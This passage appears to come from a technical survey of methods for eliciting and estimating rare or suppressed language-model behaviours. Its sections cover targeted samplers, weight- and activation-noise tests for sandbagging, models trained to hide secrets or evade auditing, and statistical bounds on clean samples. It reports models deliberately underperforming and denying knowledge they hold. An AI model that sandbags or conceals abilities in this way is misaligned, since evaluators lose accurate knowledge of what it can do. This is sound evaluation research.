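The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm gives the right proportions only if it runs long enough to move between different kinds of answer. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) explain why starting rewrites at random positions slows this down. If a model commits to a method at token 20 of a 2,000-token solution, only about 1% of rewrites start early enough to change it. Their version tends to start rewriting where the entropy of the next token has just jumped. They proved that, in a simplified model of reasoning, the number of steps needed then depends on how many decisions a solution contains rather than its length in tokens. On the 2026 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 4.8% with ordinary sampling, 9.5% with random positions and 13.1% with positions chosen by entropy.

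Like raising the temperature only at high-entropy tokens, this would help little with a refusal the model is almost certain to give. Even if the sampler started a rewrite at the refusal's opening, the low proposal temperature would usually produce the same refusal again. If the refusal's first token has a probability of 98% and the only alternative has 2%, a temperature of 0.25 reduces the alternative's probability to about one in 6 million.

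Other variants mainly save time. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) extends many candidate texts in parallel, copying those that fit the power distribution and dropping the rest. It took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 10 to 43 times for Metropolis–Hastings. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ by sampling possible continuations, which made their method more than ten times faster than Metropolis–Hastings. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to choose where to rewrite and reports speed-ups of up to 12.6 times. All of these methods are designed to sample from the power distribution, so even a perfect version would favour answers that are already likely.

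Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, measured how temperature affects a simpler kind of chain. Each step masks one random token, and a model that predicts missing words, such as BERT, fills it in. The researchers started two chains from unrelated passages, linked their random choices and counted the steps until both texts were identical. For the model RoBERTa, mixing changed from slow to fast at a temperature of about 1.5 to 2, with a higher threshold for longer texts. Well below that threshold, the two texts did not become identical within 10,000 steps.

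At low temperatures, a chain can stay in one region of meaning for hundreds or thousands of steps. It can also get trapped in text that isn't language. When Sana and colleagues filled 90 of 100 positions with exclamation marks, BERT tended to add more of them at temperatures of both 0.5 and 1. They proved that, under certain conditions, the mixing time is at least proportional to exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the score gap that holds a token in place. Barriers in Langevin dynamics have the same exponential effect. For whole texts, an α of 4 corresponds to a temperature of 0.25, which makes every barrier four times as high.

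The measured boundary doesn't apply directly to Karan and Du's sampler, which can rewrite hundreds of tokens in one step. Masked models also lack a consistent probability for a whole text. In tests of five such models, the change in log-probability from replacing two words depended on the order of replacement. GPT-2, which writes from left to right, had no such discrepancy. With a masked model, a tester therefore has no well-defined probability of a text to compare with how often a chain visits it.

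### Searching for a named behaviour

A tester who can describe a behaviour can search for it directly. Let φ(y) be 1 for every text that shows the behaviour and 0 for every other text. The target is then

σ(y) = p(y) φ(y) / Z

where Z is now the sum of p(y) φ(y) over all texts. This is the probability of the behaviour under the original model, the same quantity that a tester estimates by counting hits among ordinary draws.

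The difficulty is that φ judges finished texts, while a language model has to choose the first token before the rest exists. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a "twist" function ψ to estimate how likely the model is to turn a partial text into one that shows the behaviour. Their sampler then works as follows:

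1. It starts K texts from the same prompt.
2. It adds one token to each, drawn from a proposal q that can favour tokens with a high ψ.
3. It gives each text the weight (p/q) × (ψ after the token / ψ before it), where p is the original model's probability for the token. At the last token, φ takes the place of the new ψ.
4. It copies texts with high weights, drops texts with low ones and returns to step 2.

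Multiplying together the average weight from each step gives an estimate of Z. The estimate is correct on average even if the twists are poor, but poor twists can make it vary widely from run to run.

Suppose a suppressed answer starts with a token that has a probability of 0.1%, and the model completes the answer half the time after that token. With perfect twists, the sampler always picks that token and completes the answer. The weights are 0.001 × 0.5 at the first token and 0.5 × (1/0.5) = 1 at the second. Their product is still 0.0005, the model's true probability of giving the answer.

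Zhao and colleagues tested this on a small model that writes children's stories. They looked for stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic, which can take hundreds of thousands of ordinary draws to find. When they drew stories and weighted the finished ones, they usually found none. When they used the twists to guide the choice of each token, they estimated Z accurately with far fewer samples.

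They could check this accuracy because they had both an upper and a lower bound on log Z. The upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the target, which they found by drawing ordinary stories until one was toxic enough. If a behaviour is too rare to find this way, the tester has only the lower bound, and a low estimate may mean either that the behaviour is rare or that the twists led the sampler away from it.

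Langevin methods revise a whole passage at once. Tokens are discrete, so a gradient can't move one token slightly towards another. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, work instead with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They combine the model's log-probability with constraints in an energy:

E(y) = −log p(y) + Σ λᵢ (fᵢ(y) − εᵢ)

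Each fᵢ is a score that must stay below the limit εᵢ, such as a classifier's estimate that the text is toxic. The weight λᵢ grows while the text breaks the constraint and shrinks back towards zero once it complies. Starting from random tokens, the sampler repeatedly updates the embeddings e for up to 250 steps:

e′ = nearest token embeddings to (e − h∇E + √(2hβ) · z)

where h is the step size, z is Gaussian noise and β sets the noise strength. Without the return to real token embeddings, most low-energy results were garbled text.

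Kumar and colleagues used the method to avoid toxic text, control sentiment and include chosen keywords. A tester could reverse the toxicity constraint to look for toxic text, but the share of samples that were toxic would not measure the probability of toxic text under the model. The method gradually reduces β towards zero, which favours the lowest-energy texts, and 250 steps may be too few for the chain to mix.

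### How much the sampler supplies

A sampler that looks for a behaviour adds its own information to the output. In an extreme case, the sampler has a keyword constraint that contains a customer's phone number. Given enough steps, it should be able to make almost any language model write the number, even one that wasn't trained on it.

When the target only accepts or rejects texts, the sampler supplies log₂(1/Z) bits of information, where Z is the probability that the original model produces an accepted text. This equals the KL divergence from the target to the original model, KL(σ‖p). If a model produces a particular ten-digit number only by chance, Z is about one in 10 billion and the sampler supplies about 33 bits, enough to specify all ten digits. If the model produces the number once in 1,000 replies, the sampler supplies only about 10 bits, and the other 23 come from the model's memory.

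The tester therefore has to check any success against the original model's probabilities. For a single text, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each token at a temperature of 1, without twists, constraints or cutoffs. The result is only a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour, which may have many other wordings. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo can estimate the total probability across wordings. The tester then needs the same figure for a retrained control, preferably using twists trained separately for that model.

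A less specific target makes the result easier to interpret. The tester can target any reply containing a ten-digit number and count how often the customer's number appears. The sampler then supplies the format, and the digits come from the model. This separation is harder for toxic text, because the classifier that defines the target also encodes what toxic language looks like.

### Training on the outputs that a search finds

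Ordinary RL has little effect on a bad output once the model rarely produces it. RULE, the unlearning method that trains on sampled leaks, deals with this by drawing more answers from the model. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, instead train a second model to produce bad outputs. Its target is proportional to

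p(y) exp(−c · r(y))

where r is the reward and c sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. The factor p(y) directs the search towards bad outputs that the first model is still relatively likely to give. The first model trains with ordinary RL on its own outputs and with gradient ascent against those of the second. Since the target changes with the first model, the second has to keep finding new bad outputs.

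The researchers first tried this method, RePULSe, on DistilGPT2, with the prompt "This man is a" and outputs of at most two tokens. With outputs this short, they could calculate the exact probability that an output would contain a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary RL reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, while RePULSe reduced it to a much lower level. The two methods had nearly the same average reward.

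They then trained chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, counting a reply as bad if its reward fell below a fixed threshold. For the same number of training samples, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of bad replies. In the smaller model, this was true only where that rate was already low. Attacks with optimised prompts also seemed to succeed less often, but the researchers tested only ten.

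RePULSe uses half of its samples to train the second model, so the first gets half as many updates. With a weaker KL penalty, which slows convergence, ordinary RL did better than RePULSe for the same number of samples. RePULSe may also be harder to use on a model that rarely produces bad outputs, because the second model then has little to learn from.

The second model could also help to measure how often the first model still produces bad outputs after training. Weighting each of the second model's bad outputs by p(y)/q(y), where p and q are the first and second models' probabilities for that output, gives an estimate of this rate. But the training has already suppressed the outputs that the second model tended to find, so the estimate may miss other bad outputs. A new search model, trained from a different starting point after fine-tuning has finished, would be a fairer test.

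## Noise added to weights and activations

Fuzzing changes the model itself by adding random noise to its weights or activations, whereas the methods described so far change how a tester samples outputs. Researchers have mostly tried it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in an evaluation.

Noise may disrupt the hiding of an ability more easily than the ability itself. To fail a chemistry test on purpose, a model has to detect that it should fail and then avoid the answers it would otherwise give. Moderate noise might disrupt these extra steps and leave enough of the model's chemistry knowledge intact for its score to rise. A model already performing at its full ability has no such steps, so noise should only lower its score.

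### The improvement ratio

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, turned this idea into a test:

1. The tester scores the model on a benchmark without noise. Call this score b.
2. A program adds a separate random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and scores the noisy copy on the same questions.
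3. The program repeats this for values of σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with new noise each time.
4. It runs the whole sweep with five random seeds and keeps the highest score, m.

The result is the improvement ratio:

φ = m / b

The noise range stops at 0.01 because the models became incoherent above it. A full test compares the model with the best of about 500 noisy copies. For some models, the researchers added the noise to small adapter matrices attached to the weights, which is faster.

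Most of the models underperformed because they were prompted to. The prompt for Microsoft's Phi-3 models, for instance, said that getting most of the questions wrong was vital for the future of humanity. Two others were password-locked models, which researchers had fine-tuned to do badly unless the prompt contained a password.

Mistral Large had instructions to perform as well as possible, but one of the files it had to read contained a note from its developers. According to the note, they would erase its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5% in the subject.

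The control was the same model given an ordinary prompt, the password, or a note saying that high scores would be rewarded. The table shows some of the results. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, AI2 contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects.

| Model and benchmark | Cause of the low score | Improvement ratio | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, WMDP | Prompt | 1.18 | 1.07 |
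| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Prompt | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| Phi-3 medium, AI2 | Prompt | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | Prompt | 1.56 | 1.03 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | Password lock | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Developers' note | 1.515 | 1.075 |

Tice and colleagues repeatedly tested 17 pairings of a prompted model with a benchmark, and noise raised the score significantly in all of them. On average, a single sweep had an 82% chance of beating the highest ratio that the control reached in any sweep.

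### Prompted and trained underperformance

A model prompted to underperform is an easy case for noise, which only has to make the model follow the instruction less well. The model's weights are unchanged, and a tester could restore the ability by deleting the instruction. In one experiment, researchers told Llama 3 8B that at most x% of its answers should be correct, and its score changed with x. Noise raised the score by more than 10% for every x below 70. At higher values, the model already scored close to its normal 75%, so there was little to recover.

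Mistral Large scored 66.6% on 30 problems, and two of its 500 noisy copies solved all 30. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if every copy had solved each problem with a probability of two thirds, the chance of any perfect score among the 500 would be about 1 in 400. The two perfect copies also never mentioned the note, whose threshold Mistral Large had used to justify its wrong answers.

But even without noise, this underperformance disappeared when the researchers removed a phrase about monitoring from the prompt. The result also comes from a single test, as do those for Llama 3.1 70B.

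Only the two password-locked models had learned to underperform through fine-tuning, so only their results bear on suppressed behaviour. Noise roughly tripled one model's score and multiplied the other's by five, while neither improved noticeably when the prompt contained the password. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of each increase was due to chance.

### What the best of 500 copies adds

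Keeping the highest score favours copies that scored well by chance. The controls show some of this effect, with ratios of up to 1.14, but they probably understate it because they start from high scores. A model that already scores 75% can't have a ratio above 1.33.

Suppose instead that a model does no better than chance on a test with 100 questions and four options each. It gets about 25 right. If noise gives each copy a new set of random answers, the best of 500 copies will get 38 or 39 right, about 1.5 times the original score. Many of the ratios for prompted models on multiple-choice tests are no higher. Noisy copies of one model usually give many of the same answers, so luck probably adds less than this in practice.

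The ratio is also distorted when models deliberately answer wrongly. If a model scores 7% on a four-option test, noise that only scrambled its choices would raise its score to 25%, the level of chance. That is a ratio of 3.6 without any recovered ability. Phi-3 medium's ratio of 10.29 could mean a rise from 7% to 72%, which would be a real recovery, or from 2.5% to 26%, which would be close to guessing.

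Guessing is much less of a problem on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. But the ratio doesn't show how much of the ability came back. The locked DeepSeek model had learned to imitate Pythia, a much weaker model with 1 billion parameters, so a ratio of 5 could mean a rise from 2% to 10%. That ratio also had a standard error of 1.7.

Pythia would make a good control. Its score is low because it lacks the ability, so any gain from adding the same noise would show how much chance contributes. Tice and colleagues' controls all had the ability, and nothing was suppressing it.

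A tester can also remove the effect of selection by picking the best noisy copy on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. Each copy has fixed weights, so an ability that the noise unlocked will carry over to the second half, unlike lucky guesses.

The highest score kept rising as the researchers tried up to 100 noise vectors at a single value of σ, but luck alone would also raise the highest score as more vectors were tried. The best σ ranged from 0.0004 for a prompted Mistral 7B to 0.0052 for the locked DeepSeek model, so a tester has to search for it and can't fix one value in advance.

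### Noise in the activations

The noise can also go into the activations at one layer, which leaves the weights as they are:

h′ = h + ε

Here h is the list of activations for one token, and every entry of ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Such noise sometimes makes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, reveal information it usually withholds. In one test, the prompt contained example questions in which a square marked the correct option, followed by a question in which the square marked a wrong one. Qwen usually chose the marked option but didn't mention the square when it had to explain its choice. Adding noise at the seventh of its 28 layers made it mention the square more often. No answer mentioned a square when the prompt had none, so the guessing baseline was zero.

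Noise also improved Qwen's arithmetic when it was prompted to answer like a toddler who can't count. The gain was large when the model had to answer immediately and moderate when it reasoned step by step.

Activation noise helped much less when a password-locked DeepSeek-Math-7B had to write out solutions to competition problems. On 32 problems, it brought no gain at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the best of 100 noise vectors brought a small gain, which may have been due to chance.

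Even a small gain could help reinforcement learning, which can reward a good solution only after the model produces one. A further experiment tested this by adding noise while the model wrote 640 solutions, fine-tuning the model on up to 64 of them, and repeating the process. Adding noise never worked better than ordinary sampling.

The model's score with the password hardly fell until the noise became very strong, so the ability itself withstood weaker noise. Random noise seems not to have disabled the password lock. However, a search for vectors that strongly change a model's behaviour found one that raised the locked model's score on such problems from 3% to 23%.

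### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned three kinds of model to use a piece of information but deny knowing it:

- The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- The second follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple code, but refuses to decode it. It has 70 billion parameters, while the other two have 9 billion.
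- The third gives advice that fits either a woman or a man, but claims not to know the user's gender.

The researchers demanded the secret directly and gave each reply to a smaller language model, the auditor, which had to guess the secret. They tried various layers and strengths of activation noise on separate prompts and used the best setting in the test. They chose the temperature the same way. The table shows how often the auditor guessed correctly or, for the coded instruction, another model's rating of how closely the best of five guesses matched the instruction.

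| What the auditor received | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 1.1% | 13.4% | 50.5% |
| Also a reply with activation noise | 1.4% | 16.8% | 57.1% |
| Also a reply at high temperature | 1.6% | 23.0% | 59.8% |
| Also a reply with a prefilled opening | 4.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |

Cywiński and colleagues found no significant improvement from noise. The gain of 3.4 points for the coded instruction is larger than the reported margin of error, but far smaller than the effect of prefilling, in which the researchers wrote the first words of a reply, for example "This secret side constraint decodes to:", and let the model continue. The second and third models clearly still had access to their secrets, so the fact that noise barely helped doesn't indicate that the information was missing.

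High temperature did slightly better than noise, but mostly by making the models behave less coherently. The third model's replies sometimes included hints such as gendered emojis. The second model sometimes followed its instruction instead of answering the question about it, which let the auditor work out the instruction.

Combining noise with prefilling hardly changed the score for the secret word and lowered the other two scores. Almost nothing elicited the secret word, because the training had strongly suppressed that English word.

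### A case that nobody built for the test

Researchers had created all of these locks and secrets themselves. Several Chinese developers train their models to censor political topics, so researchers can test the same methods on models that are actually in use. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They tested the models on 90 questions that the original Qwen3-32B often answered falsely. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, supplied more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain.

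Repeated sampling at temperature 1 brought out many of these facts. The table compares single answers with ten pooled answers. In the pooled figures, a fact counts as stated if more answers stated it than contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true.

| Model | Facts stated in one answer | Stated, ten answers pooled | Contradicted, ten answers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.0% | 97.8% | 0.8% |
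| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 68.8% | 22.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.5% | 41.3% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.4% | 39.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 14.1% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8% | 26.1% | 24.8% |

These figures understate how often the truth appeared in at least one answer, because a fact stated in three answers and contradicted in four counts as contradicted. The original training had therefore suppressed much of this knowledge without destroying it.

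Activation noise helped little. Casademunt and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, adding it halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers, at two strengths for each depth. Stronger noise began to ruin the answers. After a trial on ten separate questions, they left noise out of the main comparison because of its "very limited performance".

Pushing activations in a chosen direction worked better than adding noise at the same depths and strengths. To find the direction, the researchers compared activations from prompts that asked for honesty with activations from prompts that asked for deception. Pushing towards honesty raised the share of facts stated in the pooled answers from 68.8% to 84.9% for Qwen3-32B and from 26.5% to 39.5% for the smaller model.

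A tester who relied on noise alone would have greatly underestimated the smaller model's knowledge. Fine-tuning the model to be honest on unrelated topics raised the figure to 73.2%, although the training examples contained none of the missing facts.

### Why random noise misses the lock

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied how three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters hide an ability. They averaged the activations at one layer when a model answered honestly and when it underperformed. The difference between the averages gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. They then edited the activations of the underperforming model:

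h′ = h + (t − h·v) v

where h·v is the current position along that direction and t is the average position in honest answers. Changing this one coordinate at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96% of the lost accuracy. The runs covered prompted models and models that had learned to underperform through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The edit had to come after the model had registered that it should fail and before it had settled on an answer.

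Tan and colleagues' result suggests why activation noise does so little, although they did not test noise. In a space with d dimensions, noise of length R typically moves the activations by only about R/√d in any given direction, and half the time it moves them the wrong way. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a typical push of 1 along v requires noise of length about 64. Nearly all of that noise goes in other directions, where it can damage the ability.

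Weight noise may have a better chance because it acts at every layer, including those where the model detects the password. Unlike activation noise that changes with every token, it also stays the same from one question to the next, so noise that breaks the lock on one question can often break it on others.

Success also depends on how many separate mechanisms hide the ability. Suppose any one of them is enough to hide it, and noise disables each independently with a probability of 30%. If there are five mechanisms, noise disables all of them in only 0.24% of noisy copies, or about one in 400.

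Tan and colleagues found that their one-layer edit failed at every layer when training had spread the hiding across many layers. Duddu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested weight noise on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Designing Deceptive Model Organisms that Successfully Evade Auditing*. The noise recovered much of the hidden ability from ordinary password-locked models but almost none from models trained to resist such tests.

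The ability also has to survive the noise. If each token still has a 99% chance of being correct after noise is added, a one-token multiple-choice answer is almost unaffected, but a 200-token solution has only a 13% chance of containing no errors. This fits the weak results on competition mathematics. Tice and colleagues also expect weaker effects on harder tasks such as software engineering.

The effect of model size is unclear. Larger models have more activations per layer, so random noise is less likely to push strongly in any one direction, and they may have more room to store the hiding mechanism in several places. But weight noise worked on prompted models with 70 billion parameters and on Mistral Large (about 120 billion). None of these studies tried weight noise on a fine-tuned lock in a model as large as Mistral Large.

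### When the answers can be checked

Like repeated draws, noise is most useful when the tester can check answers automatically. If one in 500 noisy copies of the model solves a programming task, the tester can run all 500 programs and keep the one that works.

A tester looking for political history or a secret word may have no such check. Even without noise, the pooled answers of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking contained more false versions of the facts than true ones, so someone who didn't already know the facts and trusted the majority would usually have believed the false version. Noise adds more errors, and a true answer may look no different from them.

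An unexpected rise in the score might be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know whether a model is sandbagging. But noise can also raise the scores of models that aren't sandbagging, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports from an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute. One possible reason is that ordinary prompts don't always bring out a model's best performance. In that case, a rise shows that the first score was too low, but the cause could be sandbagging or a poor prompt.

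## What a run of clean samples can establish

If a behaviour fails to appear in 10,000 draws, the tester knows it is rare at the tested prompts and can calculate how rare. It is much harder to show that the model has lost the behaviour, because that claim also covers prompts nobody tried and probabilities too small for sampling to detect.

### The bound for zero occurrences

Let p be the probability that one draw shows the behaviour. If the draws are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains solves

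(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Scholten and colleagues' upper limit for forgotten keywords applies the same idea to runs that do contain hits.

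| Clean draws | Upper limit on p | Occurrences still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A 95% confidence limit means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such runs would be clean. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. That chance would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

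### Why a clean run cannot show absence

No finite run of clean samples can show that a probability is zero rather than very small. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, all of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be clean. Wu and Hilton (2024) make this point in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* to explain why very rare outputs need other methods. Since a softmax never gives zero anyway, the useful comparison is with the guessing baseline b.

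A clean run is more likely at the rate b than at a higher rate p, by a factor of about exp(n(p − b)) when both rates are small. To make this factor 20, the tester needs

n ≈ 3/(p − b)

Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget a customer's ten-digit phone number, which blind guessing would produce once in ten billion draws. After 10,000 clean draws, the model might still recite the number once in 5,000 replies, which is two million times as often as blind guessing would. It would take 30 billion clean draws to bring the upper limit down to the rate of blind guessing.

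Clean draws are more informative when guesses are often right. If a control names an author's genre correctly in 10% of draws, 50 clean draws from the unlearned model put its rate below 6%. A rate below the control's suggests that training taught the model to avoid the answer.

### What the bound takes for granted

The bound applies only to the prompts in the test, or to new prompts drawn in the same way. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without designing the rewordings to trick the target. For a request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the difference, but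 in ordinary sampling, rewordings with high estimates did produce harmful answers after fewer samples.

The sampler settings must also stay the same. If the tester used a top-p cutoff and users don't, the clean run doesn't test the tokens that the cutoff removed.

The judge has to recognise the behaviour. If it catches only a share s of real occurrences, the limit becomes 3/(sn), so missing half of them doubles the limit. If the judge always misses one kind of occurrence, drawing more samples won't reveal that kind.

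False alarms cause the opposite problem. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, drawing 10,000 answers per request would by itself produce a false hit for 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues drew that many answers to each of 313 harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with at least one answer judged harmful rose from 1.6% with greedy decoding to 74.0% with 10,000 draws. For Phi-4 it rose from 1.0% to 27.1%, and for Olmo 3 7B from 0.3% to 17.9%. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rarer than one in 10,000, at least for its answers.

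Finally, the model must behave the same way when nobody is testing it. A password-locked model can produce any number of clean samples if none of the prompts contains the password. A model that detects tests could do the same without a password.

### How an average hides a few risky prompts

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 brings out a behaviour half the time, and the others never do. The average rate is 0.05%. A tester who draws one answer to each of 1,000 random prompts has a 61% chance of never seeing the behaviour, and would then correctly conclude that the average is below 0.3%. But anyone who uses one of the risky prompts will see the behaviour in about half the replies.

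Drawing repeatedly from fewer prompts has the opposite weakness. With 1,000 clean draws from each of ten random prompts, the tester can put the rate of the behaviour at each prompt below 0.3%. But ten prompts are a small sample, and up to 26% of the rest could still be risky.

These 10,000 draws are therefore worth much less than 10,000 independent ones. Kaur gives a standard correction for prompts or draws that come in groups:

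effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 results provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, and that an exact limit requires a model of how the rates vary.

Published results don't always allow such a calculation. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a harmful result for four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one.

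### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

A tester who can measure small probabilities at some prompts may be able to forecast the highest probability among many more. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt brings out the behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which is higher for riskier prompts. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

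log(share of prompts with a higher score) = aψ + b

The researchers fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extrapolate to a larger number of prompts. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose p exceeds 0.0001% for one prompt in 100 and 0.01% for one in 1,000. The factor is then 1.5, and the forecast is that p will exceed 0.2% for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000.

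Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, with requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the remaining errors were probably very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

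Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence. A model can compute this without sampling, but it is only a lower limit on the probability of the behaviour. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any prompt's probability would exceed one half.

The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, and the researchers checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Fitting the line requires probabilities above zero, which a tester with only clean samples doesn't have unless they can compute the probability of a particular wording.

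### Forecasting success after more draws

A related problem is to predict how many prompts will produce the behaviour at least once if the tester draws more answers to each. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the probabilities at different prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A setting called α controls how many prompts have a probability close to zero. After many draws, the share of prompts that are still clean then follows the kind of power law that Schaeffer and colleagues found, with α as the exponent:

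share clean after N draws = share clean after n draws × (n/N)^α

If 40% of the prompts are clean after 100 draws and α is 0.4, about 16% should still be clean after 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 draws per prompt to forecast success rates at 1,000. They report an average error of 1.66 percentage points in their abstract and 1.25 in their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

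The formula assumes that every prompt will eventually produce the behaviour. It can't identify a group of prompts where the behaviour is gone, because the Beta distribution has no separate group with a probability of zero. If no prompt has produced a hit, the best fit sets the probability to zero everywhere and predicts that the behaviour will never appear. The method can therefore extend a curve that has started to rise, but it adds no information to a clean run.

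### Reweighting samples drawn at a high temperature

A tester can make a rare answer more common by raising the temperature, then correct for the change. This is a form of importance sampling, which draws from one distribution to estimate a probability under another. If q(x) is the probability of answer x under the sampler that the tester uses, and p(x) is its probability at a temperature of 1, the estimate is

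(1/n) Σ wᵢhᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where hᵢ is 1 if answer i shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if q gives a positive probability to every answer that shows the behaviour and is possible under p. The tester therefore can't use a top-p cutoff that removes some of these answers.

In the earlier example of a suppressed token competing with 50,000 irrelevant ones, the token's probability is 0.0045% at a temperature of 1 and 0.039% at 1.5. Each hit at 1.5 therefore has a weight of 0.0045/0.039, or about 0.115. A tester would expect about four hits in 10,000 draws at 1.5, which would give an estimate of 4 × 0.115/10,000, or 0.0046%, for the probability at a temperature of 1. Drawing 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1 would probably produce no hits.

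For longer answers, the weight is a product with one factor for every token:

w = [p(x₁)/q(x₁)] × [p(x₂)/q(x₂)] × …

Small differences multiply, so the weights spread out quickly. A common measure of the damage divides the number of samples by the average squared weight. If the factors are independent, the average squared weight grows exponentially with length. Suppose that at every position one sensible token competes with 50,000 irrelevant ones whose logits are 15 lower, and that the tester raises the temperature only to 1.1. The average squared weight then grows by about 3.2% per token:

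| Length in tokens | Ordinary draws that 10,000 weighted samples are worth |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5,300 |
| 100 | 420 |
| 200 | 18 |
| 500 | 0.001 |

At 200 tokens, a typical text has a weight of about 0.001, although the average weight must be 1. A few unusual texts account for almost all the weight, so most estimates will be far too low and an occasional one far too high.

Raising the temperature for only the first token avoids this, because every later factor is 1. Angell and colleagues use a different sampler, which pushes the model's activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely, and they can likewise switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. They can also mix the original and steered models' probabilities for each token. If the original model supplies a tenth of the mixture, no single factor can be larger than 10.

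Estimates from 1,000 reweighted samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary draws. Overall, reweighting needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison left out requests for which the ordinary draws had found nothing, so it doesn't check the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5 7B was exactly zero, but rewording the request raised it to 14%.

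Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reweight whole texts instead. They sample from

p(x) exp(−λφ(x)) / Z

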